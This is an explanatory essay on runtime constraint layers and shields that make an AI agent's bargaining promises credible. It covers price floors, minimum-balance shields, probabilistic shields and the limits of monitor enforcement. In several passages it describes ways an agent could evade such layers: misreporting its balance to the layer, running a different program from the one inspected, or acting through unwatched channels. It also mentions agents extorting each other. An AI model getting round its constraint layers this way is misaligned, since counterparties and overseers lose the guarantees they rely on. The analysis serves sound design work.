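# Verifiable constraint layers around learned policies as a means of commitment

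## Why put a promise in a wrapper instead of in the neural network?

An AI agent is software that acts for someone, for example by negotiating prices, placing orders, moving money, or writing and running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In most agents today, a trained neural network picks the actions. That network, together with the software that runs it, is the agent's learned policy. Training adjusted a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs scored well. Nobody wrote the policy's rules down, and even the developers find out what it does in a new situation mostly by trying it.

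A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions so that others will rely on it. It is credible if the counterparty, meaning whoever must decide whether to rely on it, has good reason to expect the agent to keep it. An agent can produce the sentence "I will not sell below 80" as easily as any other, but producing it does not constrain the agent's policy.

One remedy is to leave the network as it is and put the promise in a constraint layer, a small separate component that permits, blocks or replaces the actions the learned policy proposes. More elaborate layers also compute where an action would lead, but a promise about price can need only a very short rule. If the proposed message accepts a price below 80, the layer sends a refusal instead; otherwise it sends the message unchanged. The counterparty then has to judge a few lines of code and whether they really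 govern the agent.

### What a bargainer gains by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of why someone would want fewer options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can insist on paying only $16,000, but a seller who knows his situation knows that he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house.

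So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, on the record, that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer needs to bluff about refusing to go higher, and a true claim is easier for him to prove than a bluff. The seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling put the general point as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of it in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself.

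The bet can fail in ways that matter for software too. If the seller doesn't see or understand the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Visible loopholes also weaken a commitment. Schelling makes this point about threats, where the other side can foresee the excuse that will let the threatener back down.

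One of the devices he discusses is a bargaining agent whose instructions are visibly difficult or impossible to change. For example, a messenger carries an offer, and the principal is too far away to send new instructions before the time limit on bargaining runs out. That messenger is about as close as the essay comes to a constraint layer.

### A price floor, with numbers

Suppose a seller's agent has an item worth 40 to it and 100 to the buyer, and both sides know these values. The buyer makes one final offer, which the seller's agent accepts or refuses.

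An unbound seller accepts 40, or a penny more if it needs a strict gain, since selling at 40 is no worse than keeping the item. The buyer therefore offers 40 and takes the entire gain of 60. A constraint layer with a price floor of 80 refuses any sale below that price. If the buyer is certain that the floor binds, its best offer is 80, which gives the buyer a gain of 20 and the seller a gain of 40. The floor moves 40 from the buyer to the seller by blocking sales the seller would otherwise have accepted, while the total gain stays at 60.

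Buyers will rarely be certain, though. Let p be the probability that the buyer assigns to the floor being binding. An offer of 80 gains the buyer 20 either way. An offer of 40 gains 60 if the floor is a bluff and nothing if it is real, so on average it gains 60(1 − p). Offers in between do worse than 40, because a binding floor blocks them too and an unbound seller would have taken less. The buyer therefore offers 80 only if

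20 ≥ 60(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

For a floor at some other price f between 40 and 100, the same steps give a threshold of (f − 40)/60. The buyer's belief must be at least 1/3 for a floor of 60 and about 0.92 for a floor of 95, so a seller that sets a higher floor must provide better evidence. Equivalently, a buyer with belief p will meet a floor as high as 40 + 60p.

A real floor is wasted if the buyer doubts it. At p = 0.6 the buyer offers 40, because an expected gain of 24 beats a certain 20. The layer rejects the offer, and a gain of 60 that the two could have divided is lost. The seller is no worse off than it would have been unbound, but only because the buyer makes the only offer, so a sale at 40 would gain the seller nothing. If the buyer believes in a fake floor, the seller gets the full 80. A dishonest seller therefore needs only the appearance of a floor, and a buyer who knows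 this will not change p much in response to an announcement.

Such devices can also be dangerous when both sides have them. If the buyer's agent has its own rule against paying more than 60, the two rules permit no sale. Schelling described the same accident with binding letters that cross in the post. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies cooperation failures between powerful AIs, raises the same worry in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The agenda gives a subagent bound to auditable instructions as an example of a credible commitment by an AI, and warns that the ability to make such commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

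The price floor is a commitment the buyer would rather not face, but buyers welcome many other commitments. If a seller's agent promises not to sell the item to anyone else before Friday, the buyer wants the promise to be binding as much as the seller does. Schelling pointed out that corporations count the right to be sued among their legal privileges, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. The buyer can safely have the power to waive the Friday promise, but a price floor would not protect the seller if the buyer could waive it.

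### Why the network itself is hard to trust

The obvious alternative is to train the promise into the network and let the counterparty inspect the weights. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) and interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network is computing) among the capabilities that AIs might develop for making and verifying commitments. For the price floor, the buyer would have to establish that no message from anyone, however cleverly worded, leads this network to accept 79, which can't be read directly from the weights.

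In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä (Center on Long-Term Risk) doubts that a more intelligent observer would be enough to make a neural network readable. She notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neural connections, and that after years of effort researchers had still mostly failed to understand the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. She adds that even if an agent rebuilt itself into something readable, it could have changed something relevant in its environment beforehand, which the inspection would miss.

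This may be too pessimistic. A very capable AI may be able to detect a hidden intention in another network more easily than the network's owner can hide it, which would remove part of the case for a separate layer. But a buyer who has to make an offer today cannot rely on a method that may never be developed.

Records of past behaviour are easier to obtain, and they provide some evidence. If a seller's agent has refused every offer below 80 in a hundred earlier sales, p should go up. But an agent that intends to cheat once, on a large deal, has good reason to be honest on the small ones. Leskelä argues that this problem gets worse as stakes rise in a contest for expansion, because the winner may eliminate its rivals and so has fewer future dealings to protect. A record is also evidence only about the policy that produced it, and the principal may have retrained the network since.

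A short program is easier to inspect than a neural network. The buyer, or an expert the buyer hires, can read all of it, test it on offers of 79.99 and 80, and, for a rule this small, prove that it blocks every acceptance below 80. The proof makes no assumption about the learned policy, so it holds even if the network is greedy, makes mistakes or is swayed by a persuasive buyer. It covers only actions that reach the program.

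### Leskelä's case for simple mechanisms, and her doubts

Leskelä sorts the ways AI systems might make commitments into several families. Agents might read each other's source code or internal workings. They might jointly build an arbitrator, with far more computing power than any of them, to judge whether a commitment is sincere. They might pass trust along a network, so that A and C, who cannot read each other, both deal through B, whom each has its own reasons to trust. A principal might send a delegate with different incentives, though a delegate as complicated as its principal is no easier to read. Another family relies on reputation and punishment. She evaluates each approach by how wide a range of commitments it can express, how much it depends on a particular kind of AI, and what resources it requires.

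Constraint layers belong to the family she calls automated approaches. She argues that such a mechanism can be simple enough for outsiders to see unambiguously how it works, because it separates the commitment from the rest of the agent's thinking. Her examples come from people and states, such as companies making investments they cannot reverse and armies mobilising troops who would be too costly to recall. The Soviet Union presumably built a nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could trigger so that retaliation would need hardly any human decision. Its leaders barely mentioned it to outsiders, which by Schelling's reasoning lost most of the benefit.

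The automated approach looks good on two of Leskelä's criteria. A price check works the same way whatever neural network sits behind it, and it adds almost no overhead. But the approach supports a narrower range of commitments. Leskelä expects that "most interesting contracts could likely not be represented at all" in mechanisms simple enough to verify. She thinks such mechanisms suit destructive threats better than complicated voluntary trades, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to use them for cooperation. They also misfire in circumstances their designers did not foresee.

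Her other doubt is that a simple device doesn't remove the intelligent agent, which may have arranged its surroundings so that it can defect after all. For the price floor this seems the more serious objection. If the buyer's final offer is 60, a sale would gain the seller 20 and the buyer 40, so both would like a way round the floor, and the seller is a capable agent running right next to it. Schelling noticed that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties likewise have an interest in undoing it. A buyer who expects the seller to find a way round the floor will set p low from the start.

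The doubt about representation is less serious than it first appears, because the constraint layer doesn't have to encode the whole contract. It can enforce only the clause that the counterparty distrusts and leave the rest to courts, reputation or goodwill. This works for a promise like "no sale below 80", which can be checked by comparing two numbers. A constraint layer is little help with "negotiate in good faith", because no such simple check exists. It is an open question how many valuable promises can be checked as easily as a price floor, and Leskelä gives an expectation but doesn't count them.

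### The kernel, the context and four checks

Schelling lists the time lock on a bank vault among his commitment devices because a robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the door before morning. If a shop owner promises her insurer that no cash will leave the premises overnight and buys a safe with a time lock, the insurer no longer has to trust the staff to resist temptation. It instead has to trust the safe and everything else needed for a closed safe to mean that the cash is still there.

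The safe is the kernel of this arrangement, a computing term for the small central part of a system on which the rest depends. An inspector can test the kernel directly, by checking that the bolt holds, the clock keeps time and the lock accepts no override code. Everything else is the context, including whether the staff put the takings in the safe, whether there is a second till, and whether someone could carry the safe out of the door. These questions call for ordinary judgement about people and premises, and the answers are seldom as firm as the result of a test on a lock.

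When the kernel is a price floor a few lines long, the buyer can read it in a minute. Nearly everything left to verify is context, and this requires four checks.

The buyer has to check identity, meaning that the program it read is the one now running in front of the seller's policy, since a seller can show one file and run another. It also has to check coverage, meaning that every action that could complete a sale passes through the layer, including actions taken through a second account or an unwatched email address. It has to check meaning, because a sale recorded at 80 with a rebate of 40 the next day satisfies the rule but brings the net price below the floor. Finally, it has to check permanence, because a floor doesn't bind the principal if the principal can delete it when a final offer of 60 arrives.

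The floor binds only if all four checks hold, so p cannot be higher than the buyer's confidence in the weakest one. If the buyer has confidence of 0.9 in each and the four are independent, p is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, which is just below 2/3, so the buyer offers 40. Assuming independence probably makes p too low, because a seller who would cheat on one point would likely cheat on others, and correlated failures make it more likely that all four checks hold. But a buyer who is sure of three checks and only 60 per cent sure of the fourth still offers 40.

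## How does a constraint layer act on a learned policy?

The price floor is an action filter, a constraint layer that tests each proposed action against a rule without computing its consequences. This is usually enough for a sale price, because the price of a completed sale rarely changes.

Other promises concern a quantity that keeps changing after the agent acts. Suppose a buying agent promises its lender that the agent's balance will never fall below 20 units. Each purchase costs up to 40 units, the agent learns the exact price only after ordering, and a delivery fee of 10 units always follows.

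### A filter that allows one purchase too many

The obvious filter permits a purchase if at least 20 would remain after paying the highest possible price. At a balance of 60 it permits the purchase, because 60 − 40 = 20. Then the fee falls due and leaves 10, so the agent breaks its promise even though every action passed the filter. The filter cannot block the fee because the agent must pay it.

Anyone who notices the problem can fix it by raising the minimum balance for a purchase to 70. That is easy with one kind of purchase and one fee, but people will sometimes miscalculate the minimum when there are several suppliers, fees that arrive after different delays, and income in between. A shield, which is meant for such cases, is a constraint layer that engineers compute from a model of the environment so that every action it permits leaves the agent some way to stay safe afterwards.

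### Working backwards to the safe set

The model must list the possible states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the ways the environment can respond. For the lender's promise, each state records the balance and whether a fee is due. When no fee is due, the agent can buy or wait. If it buys, the environment sets a price from 0 to 40 and a fee becomes due, which the agent must pay before doing anything else.

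The computation treats this as a game in which the environment may choose the worst prices for the agent, and the agent loses if its balance ever drops below 20. It first removes every state with a balance below 20. It then removes the states in which a fee is due and the balance is below 30, because paying the fee will break the rule whatever the agent does. Next it looks for other states from which the environment could force the agent into a removed state. There are none here, because an agent with at least 20 and no fee due can wait. The remaining states, which form the safe set, have a balance of at least 20 with no fee due or at least 30 with a fee due.

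In general, the safe set W is the largest set of states that all satisfy the rule and that each offer the agent at least one action that keeps it inside W, however the environment responds. The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state in W. Buying from a balance b leads, at worst, to b − 40 with a fee due, so the shield permits it only if

b − 40 ≥ 30, which means b ≥ 70.

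An agent with 60 is still in the safe set and may keep waiting, but it may not buy. The agent doesn't know the price when it orders, so the layer blocks even a purchase that would have cost 25 and left 25 after the fee. If suppliers quoted a binding price c beforehand, the model could include the quote and the condition for buying would become b ≥ c + 30. An agent with 60 could then buy anything priced at 30 or less, and the lender would be just as safe.

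*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this construction to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper proves that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. It also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would carry a real chance of a later violation no matter what the agent did next. Both proofs cover only safety properties, which require that something never happens, and not promises that something eventually will.

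One of their examples has the same structure as the lender's case. A tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flowed out. A filter that checked only whether the tank was currently full would let the valve open at 98 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve could close.

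Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states, but the program built the shield in under a second on a desktop computer. Shields for a simulated car and for robots in two grid mazes took 2 seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of the simulation.

Those times depend on the rule and the model, not on the size of the neural network, which isn't used in the construction. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. The lender's shield, for example, has to track the balance and the fees, but not what the agent buys or why. This makes shields plausible for commitments by very large networks, provided that the promise concerns only a few quantities.

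### Before the choice or after it

Engineers can put a shield before or after the policy's decision. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the policy chooses and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one.

A post-shield works on a finished policy that has no information about the shield, so a principal can license a network from another company and add the shield afterwards. A pre-shield needs a policy that can accept a list of permitted actions, which not every learning method produces.

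Someone has to decide which action a post-shield substitutes. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues accepts any fixed choice of safe action. In a refinement, the policy ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves the choice to the user, who might pick the least risky action available or a standard one such as braking. In a negotiation, if the seller's policy tries to accept 60, the layer could substitute a refusal or a counteroffer of 80. Both respect the floor, but the refusal may end the talks, while the counteroffer keeps them open.

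A policy trained behind a post-shield may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the trainer can penalise the policy for proposing it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear from the final policy. Alternatively, the trainer can give the unsafe proposal the reward earned by the substitute action, but training then doesn't discourage such proposals. Knowing that an agent was trained behind a shield therefore gives a lender no assurance about what the agent would do without one.

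### Switching to a simpler controller

Control engineers use a related arrangement called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complicated, high-performing controller, whose behaviour nobody can prove safe, with a simple controller proven safe within certain limits. A monitor leaves the complicated controller in charge until the system comes close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, then switches to the simple one.

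The buying agent's simple controller could be a program that never orders anything and pays each fee when it is due. The monitor would have to switch to this program whenever the policy tried to buy with less than 70, so the result is the same as with the shield. The results match in this example because waiting is the safest thing the agent can do. A less safe controller can recover from fewer states, so the monitor has to switch earlier and the learned policy has less freedom to act.

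*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a method that writes the constraint layer as a program of about six lines. For a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, the program calculates the command that a simple linear controller would issue, by multiplying the angle and the speed of rotation each by a fixed number and adding the results. If the neural network's command differs from this by more than about 0.22, the program issues the linear controller's command instead. Otherwise, it lets the network's command through.

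Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated control problems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and a line of four cars, with networks of 0.4 to 7 million neurons. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Without a shield, an average of 79 runs in 1,000 broke the safety rule. With Aegis, none did. An earlier method called VRL, which predicts the next state and tests it with a long polynomial formula, also brought violations down to zero but cost more to run:

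| Average over eight systems | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to produce the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

The layer intervened 313 times in 5 million steps across 1,000 runs, or about once in every 16,000 decisions. It still slowed the networks' settling into a steady state, from an average of 13.3 steps without the shield to 23.6 with it, nearly as slow as the linear controllers alone, which took 25.1.

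The proof covers only the linear controller, which the method verifies on an approximate model inferred from the system's responses. The switching threshold, 0.22 for the pendulum, comes from a search over simulated runs for a value that avoids both violations and needless interventions. The proof does not rule out a state in which the network's command differs by 0.21 and does harm. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is good evidence, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and a counterparty also has to assume that real use resembles the simulations.

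The choice of that number matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced the optimised values with random ones, violations rose to 117 in 1,000, more than with no shield. A counterparty can read a program like this in a minute but can't tell from it whether 0.22 is the right number. By contrast, anyone with the model can check the 70 in the lender's shield by deriving it again.

### When the promise allows some risk

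The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. When almost every action carries some tiny risk, they block almost everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore introduced a shield based on probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of reaching a bad state, using a model that specifies the probability of each outcome.

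Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. In symbols,

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the action if this risk is no higher than a threshold δ. If no action in a state meets the threshold, their shield falls back on the least risky ones, so an agent that ends up in a bad enough position can act above the threshold with the shield's permission.

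Suppose one purchase in twenty costs more than 30. An agent that buys with a balance of 60 then breaks its promise with probability 0.05, since any price up to 30 leaves enough for the fee. A shield with δ = 0.05 permits the purchase. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, and the calculation assumes safe behaviour afterwards, so the risk over the life of the loan can be much higher than 5 per cent. If income brings the balance back to 60 before each purchase, the shield permits each one. With independent prices, the chance of at least one violation passes one half at the fourteenth purchase, because 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51.

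Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this is a general problem with the older probabilistic shields, and they prove that it can't be fully fixed. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a sequence of choices with uncertain outcomes.) For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both keep the total risk below the limit for every policy and avoid interfering with policies that already respect it.

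A small example is enough for the proof. Suppose the lender accepts a total risk of one half, and a coin toss sends the agent to supplier A or supplier B. Each supplier offers a reckless deal that is certain to break the promise and a careful deal that is certain to keep it. An agent that would be reckless at only one supplier has a total risk of one half, which is within the limit, while an agent that would be reckless at both is certain to break its promise. When an agent proposes the reckless deal at A, the shield has no record of what it would have done at B. If the shield blocks the deal, it interferes with the agent that is reckless only at A. If it permits the deal, it must block the reckless deal at B in case the agent is reckless at both, and then it interferes with the agent that is reckless only at B.

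So the designer has to give something up. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible on the paths it didn't take. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but in the example it permits both reckless deals, and the total risk is 1. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, so it keeps the limit and blocks both deals. Other shields, between these two, settle in advance where the agent may take risks, for instance at A but not at B. The optimistic shield is close to useless for a commitment, because the counterparty was relying on the limit. The principal should bear the burden of caution, which is that its agent loses some harmless options.

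A shield may be able to keep risk within a limit while still allowing most of a policy's choices. One construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of what the policy has tried to do. It adds each choice to the permitted ones if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, a reward-seeking agent without a shield had a 24 per cent chance of reaching a bad state. An older-style probabilistic shield allowed all the agent's actions, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent. A classical shield brought the risk to zero but allowed only about 21 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed about 66 per cent and kept the risk at 20 per cent. In a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, the older-style shield left the risk at 48 per cent.

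The benefit varied between tasks, and in several the new shields allowed hardly more than the classical one. They also use more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, because they must account for how the agent reached its present state. The classical shield's single number is much easier for a lender to inspect.

### Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts mostly through tool calls. The model writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments, for example a payment function with an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software carries out the request. A rule engine between the model and that software checks each request against a list of rules, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve. After a refusal, the model typically receives an error message and tries something else.

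Most such rules are action filters. The price floor would refuse any call to the offer-accepting function with a price argument below 80. An engine that keeps records can also enforce a rule about a series of calls, such as a daily spending limit. It could enforce the lender's rule too, by refusing purchases when the balance is below 70. But it would enforce a limit of 60 just as reliably, so it offers no protection if the person who works out the limit gets it wrong.

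Having software compute a shield for tool calls, instead of doing the sum by hand, looks hard when the agent has broad powers. A shield needs a model of what each action can lead to, and nobody has a usable model of everything that might follow from an email to a supplier or a command that runs arbitrary code. But the model needs to cover only what the promise is about. If only a handful of functions can change the balance, a shield for the balance can be as small as the one above, even though the agent also reads documents and writes letters. The good results from pendulums and drones are weak evidence about tool calls, because those systems have a few measured quantities and a fixed set of commands, while a language-model agent can often reach the same result through many different calls.

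Free text is harder to constrain than function arguments. A rule can compare a price argument with 80, but an agent that can send email can accept an offer in a sentence, and no numerical comparison will reliably catch every way of writing it. A second language model could read the outgoing messages and may catch many of these acceptances, but this puts a neural network back into a layer whose main attraction was not having one. A cleaner solution is to make acceptance by email legally ineffective, so that only the structured function can complete a sale. Stricter systems require a machine-checked proof with each call.

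### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for the lender's shield shows that the balance stays at 20 or above if the model of the world is accurate. If the delivery fee rises to 15, an agent that buys with 70 can end up with 15. The model can also be wrong about the order of events. Suppose the agent can place a second order before the first fee is due, and the shield checks only that the balance is at least 70. Starting from 110, the shield permits a purchase that leaves 70 and then another that leaves 30. The two fees then bring the balance to 10.

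The original construction makes such errors worse because the shield permits everything once the environment departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, which then enters what they call a paradise state, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. This makes sense mathematically and keeps the shield from blocking more than it can justify. In a commitment, however, one unexpected fee could switch off the protection. A designer working for the lender would instead want the layer to stop all purchases as soon as it detects something the model excludes.

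Without a reliable model, engineers can estimate one from data, but the promise then needs more qualifications. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses observed transitions to estimate a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The guarantee also carries a confidence level, because the data might be misleading. A lender would be told something like "with 95 per cent confidence, the agent can keep its reserve through the next 30 purchases with probability 0.99", which is much weaker than "never below 20".

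A layer that keeps learning while it operates is even harder to vouch for. Hashimoto and colleagues caution that their guarantee holds for a set fixed in advance and doesn't automatically extend to a shield that uses the same data to find the set and then keeps updating. Heck and colleagues found a related problem in a setting where the model is fully known. Their shield stays within its limit if it updates between episodes, but updating after every step can let the total risk exceed the limit, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own. A counterparty therefore has reason to prefer a layer that doesn't change while the promise is in force.

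The shield also has to establish which state the agent is in. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates raw observations into states of the model, and a mistake in that function can make everything computed afterwards wrong. If the layer reads a balance of 70 when the true figure is 65, it permits a purchase that can leave 15. When the error has a known maximum, the layer can add a margin. For example, if readings may be up to 5 too high, it can require a reading of at least 75. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy readings by adjusting the policy's choices according to how likely each action is to be safe. This makes the policy safer on average, but a lender who was promised a minimum balance would probably prefer the margin. The source of the reading also matters, because a learned policy that reports the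 balance to the layer can get any purchase approved by reporting 70.

The last assumption is that other people's choices can be treated as chance. A probabilistic model draws a supplier's price from a distribution, which is reasonable for a supplier with thousands of customers and no interest in this one. But a supplier who would profit from the agent's default might charge 40 every time the balance was 60, making the 5 per cent risk a certainty. Pranger and Könighofer replace chance with an opponent who picks the worst response, so their shields hold against anything that opponent can do within the model. In the lender's case this brings the limit back to 70. The shield then blocks more purchases, but the other side in a bargain usually has an interest in the outcome, and the odds observed before the commitment may no longer hold once the other side learns of it.

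## Which promises can a constraint layer enforce?

The price floor and the lender's minimum balance both forbid certain actions, so a layer can enforce them by blocking those actions. When people bargain, they also promise to pay by Friday, to match a rival's offer or to keep a fact secret. Whether a layer can enforce one of these promises depends on what it can observe and what it can do besides block actions.

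### What a monitor can do by halting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

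A single trace, meaning a record of actions in order, is enough to show why. Suppose a seller has promised to deliver an item eventually, and the trace begins:

buyer pays 80 → seller's agent answers an email → seller's agent lists another item → …

A monitor that works by halting the agent cannot enforce a seller's promise to "eventually deliver" an item. However many steps pass without delivery, the seller hasn't broken the promise, because delivery could still come next. The monitor therefore never detects a violation, and if it halts the agent anyway, the item will never arrive. The promise is a liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens, and no finite record can show that such a property has been violated.

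For the price floor, the trace might be "buyer offers 60 → seller's agent accepts 60". The second step breaks the rule and no later step can undo the violation, so the monitor halts the agent just before it accepts.

More generally, a monitor that lets a run break the rule because later steps might repair it has no remedy if the agent stops first. The monitor therefore has to forbid any partial run that doesn't already satisfy the rule and catch every violation after finitely many steps. Only safety properties allow this. Schneider adds that little changes if the monitor replaces the forbidden step with a harmless one, as a post-shield does.

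Safety properties are also easy to combine, because blocking more actions never violates one. A seller can run a price floor and a spending limit as two separate layers, and both will hold.

Schneider gives the commercial example of a monitor that, once a customer has paid, blocks every action by the provider except serving that customer. The provider can still choose to do nothing. A seller's agent with hundreds of other sales waiting would probably deliver so that it could proceed with them, but an agent whose principal is about to close the business would have no reason to deliver.

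### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors with more options, called edit automata, which can suppress an action the program proposes and insert one it didn't propose. Such a monitor can report to the program that an action has gone through while holding it back, then release it once the whole sequence of actions is acceptable.

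Suppose a software seller promises never to charge a buyer without sending a licence key, but its agent always charges first. The promise is broken from the time of the charge until the key is sent. A halting monitor would have to block the charge, so no sale could happen. An edit automaton holds the charge until the agent proposes to send the key, then releases both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can check the rule on any finite run and that doing nothing satisfies it. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it infinitely often reaches a point where the run so far satisfies the property. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that an agent that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor can enforce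 this rule by holding back all the agent's actions until the agent proposes the audit. If the agent never does, nobody outside sees any action, and the rule is satisfied. A rule that inaction satisfies may suit an auditor, but it doesn't guarantee that a buyer will receive a delivery.

A constraint layer cannot enforce some ordinary promises. For example, a dealer might promise to settle every debt eventually, but always take on a new debt before paying the previous one. The dealer pays every debt, but always has one outstanding. A monitor that holds back the dealer's actions until all debts are paid will never release them.

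In practice, a monitor also can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the agent needs the reply, since the reply has to come from someone outside. This rules out holding back most of a negotiation, which consists largely of messages and replies. And it can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have, so it can't force a payment without the key that authorizes it.

### Promises to act by a date

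Bargaining promises differ in what they demand, and so in what the layer needs:

| Demand | Example | Evidence of a breach | What the layer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Never sell below 80 | A sale below 80 | Power to block sales |
| Act by a date | Deliver within 30 days | Day 30 ends without delivery | A clock and the means to perform |
| Respond to another's act | Refund 10 if a rival charges less | A lower rival price and no refund | A view of the rival's price, and the money |
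| Keep a secret or ignore a fact | Price without regard to the buyer's urgency | A difference between two runs | Control over what the policy learns |

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property because a finite record can then show a violation. For example, a record that reaches the end of day 30 with no payment shows that a promise to "pay within 30 days" was broken, while no finite record can show that a promise to "eventually pay" was broken.

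Halting a system can't enforce a promise to act by a deadline, because the passing of time breaks the promise and a monitor can't stop time. Schneider noticed this limit, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made it precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one of the paper's examples, a system must deliver within three time units of a request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the system has broken no rule, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it.

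Their contrasting example forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this because the violation would be a login, which it can block. A layer can likewise enforce "make no new offer for three days after a refusal" by blocking alone, but it cannot enforce "answer every offer within three days" that way. A halting layer can also enforce a deadline counted in the agent's own actions instead of days, such as "deliver before making ten more sales", though the agent may again choose to stop selling.

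To compel payment, the layer needs its own clock, because an agent that is about to default may propose nothing for the layer to act on. It also needs control of the money, because a payment instruction fails if the account is empty or the bank won't accept the layer's signature. Custody solves this second problem by having the layer itself hold the money, key or document that the commitment concerns. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a layer that holds a travel agency's fee of 300 euros and refunds it to the client if the agency's agent hasn't completed the job after 30 days.

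A layer can't take custody of a piano in the same way, but it can hold the buyer's 80, pay it to the seller when the piano arrives, and return it to the buyer on day 31 if the piano hasn't arrived. In the running example, the seller then chooses between receiving 80 and keeping an item worth 40 to it, so it does better to deliver unless someone else offers more than 80. If a rival buyer might offer 95, the seller could also put down a deposit that it forfeits if it doesn't deliver. Any deposit above 15 makes delivery the better choice. The layer then enforces "deliver or forfeit the deposit", which works like the bet in Schelling's house sale. It also needs evidence of delivery, and a courier's record may not settle whether the buyer received a working piano.

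### Threats and rewards

A threat is usually a promise to take an action that hurts the other side and that the threatener would rather not take when the time comes. A layer that only blocks actions can't carry it out. Suppose the seller's agent threatens to publish a damaging report if the buyer walks away. Once the buyer has left, the agent would lose 10 by publishing and gain nothing, so it doesn't publish, and the layer has no action to block. The layer could freeze the agent until the report appears, but an agent with little other business might accept the freeze.

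The layer could carry out the threat only if it held the report and the password for posting it, and could detect that the buyer had left. A promised reward has the same requirements. If the seller offers a refund of 10 whenever a rival charges less, the layer has to hold the 10 and have access to the rival's price.

A layer can enforce a threat to refuse something just by blocking actions. The price floor, for example, is in effect a threat to walk away from any offer below 80. A layer can likewise make an agent refuse all future business with a buyer who cheats.

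This qualifies Leskelä's expectation that simple mechanisms suit destructive threats. The mechanism can be simple, but it has to control the means of destruction, which a filter on outgoing actions doesn't. A filter can, however, stop an agent from carrying out a threat, so people worried about AI agents extorting each other have a reason to prefer layers that can only block actions.

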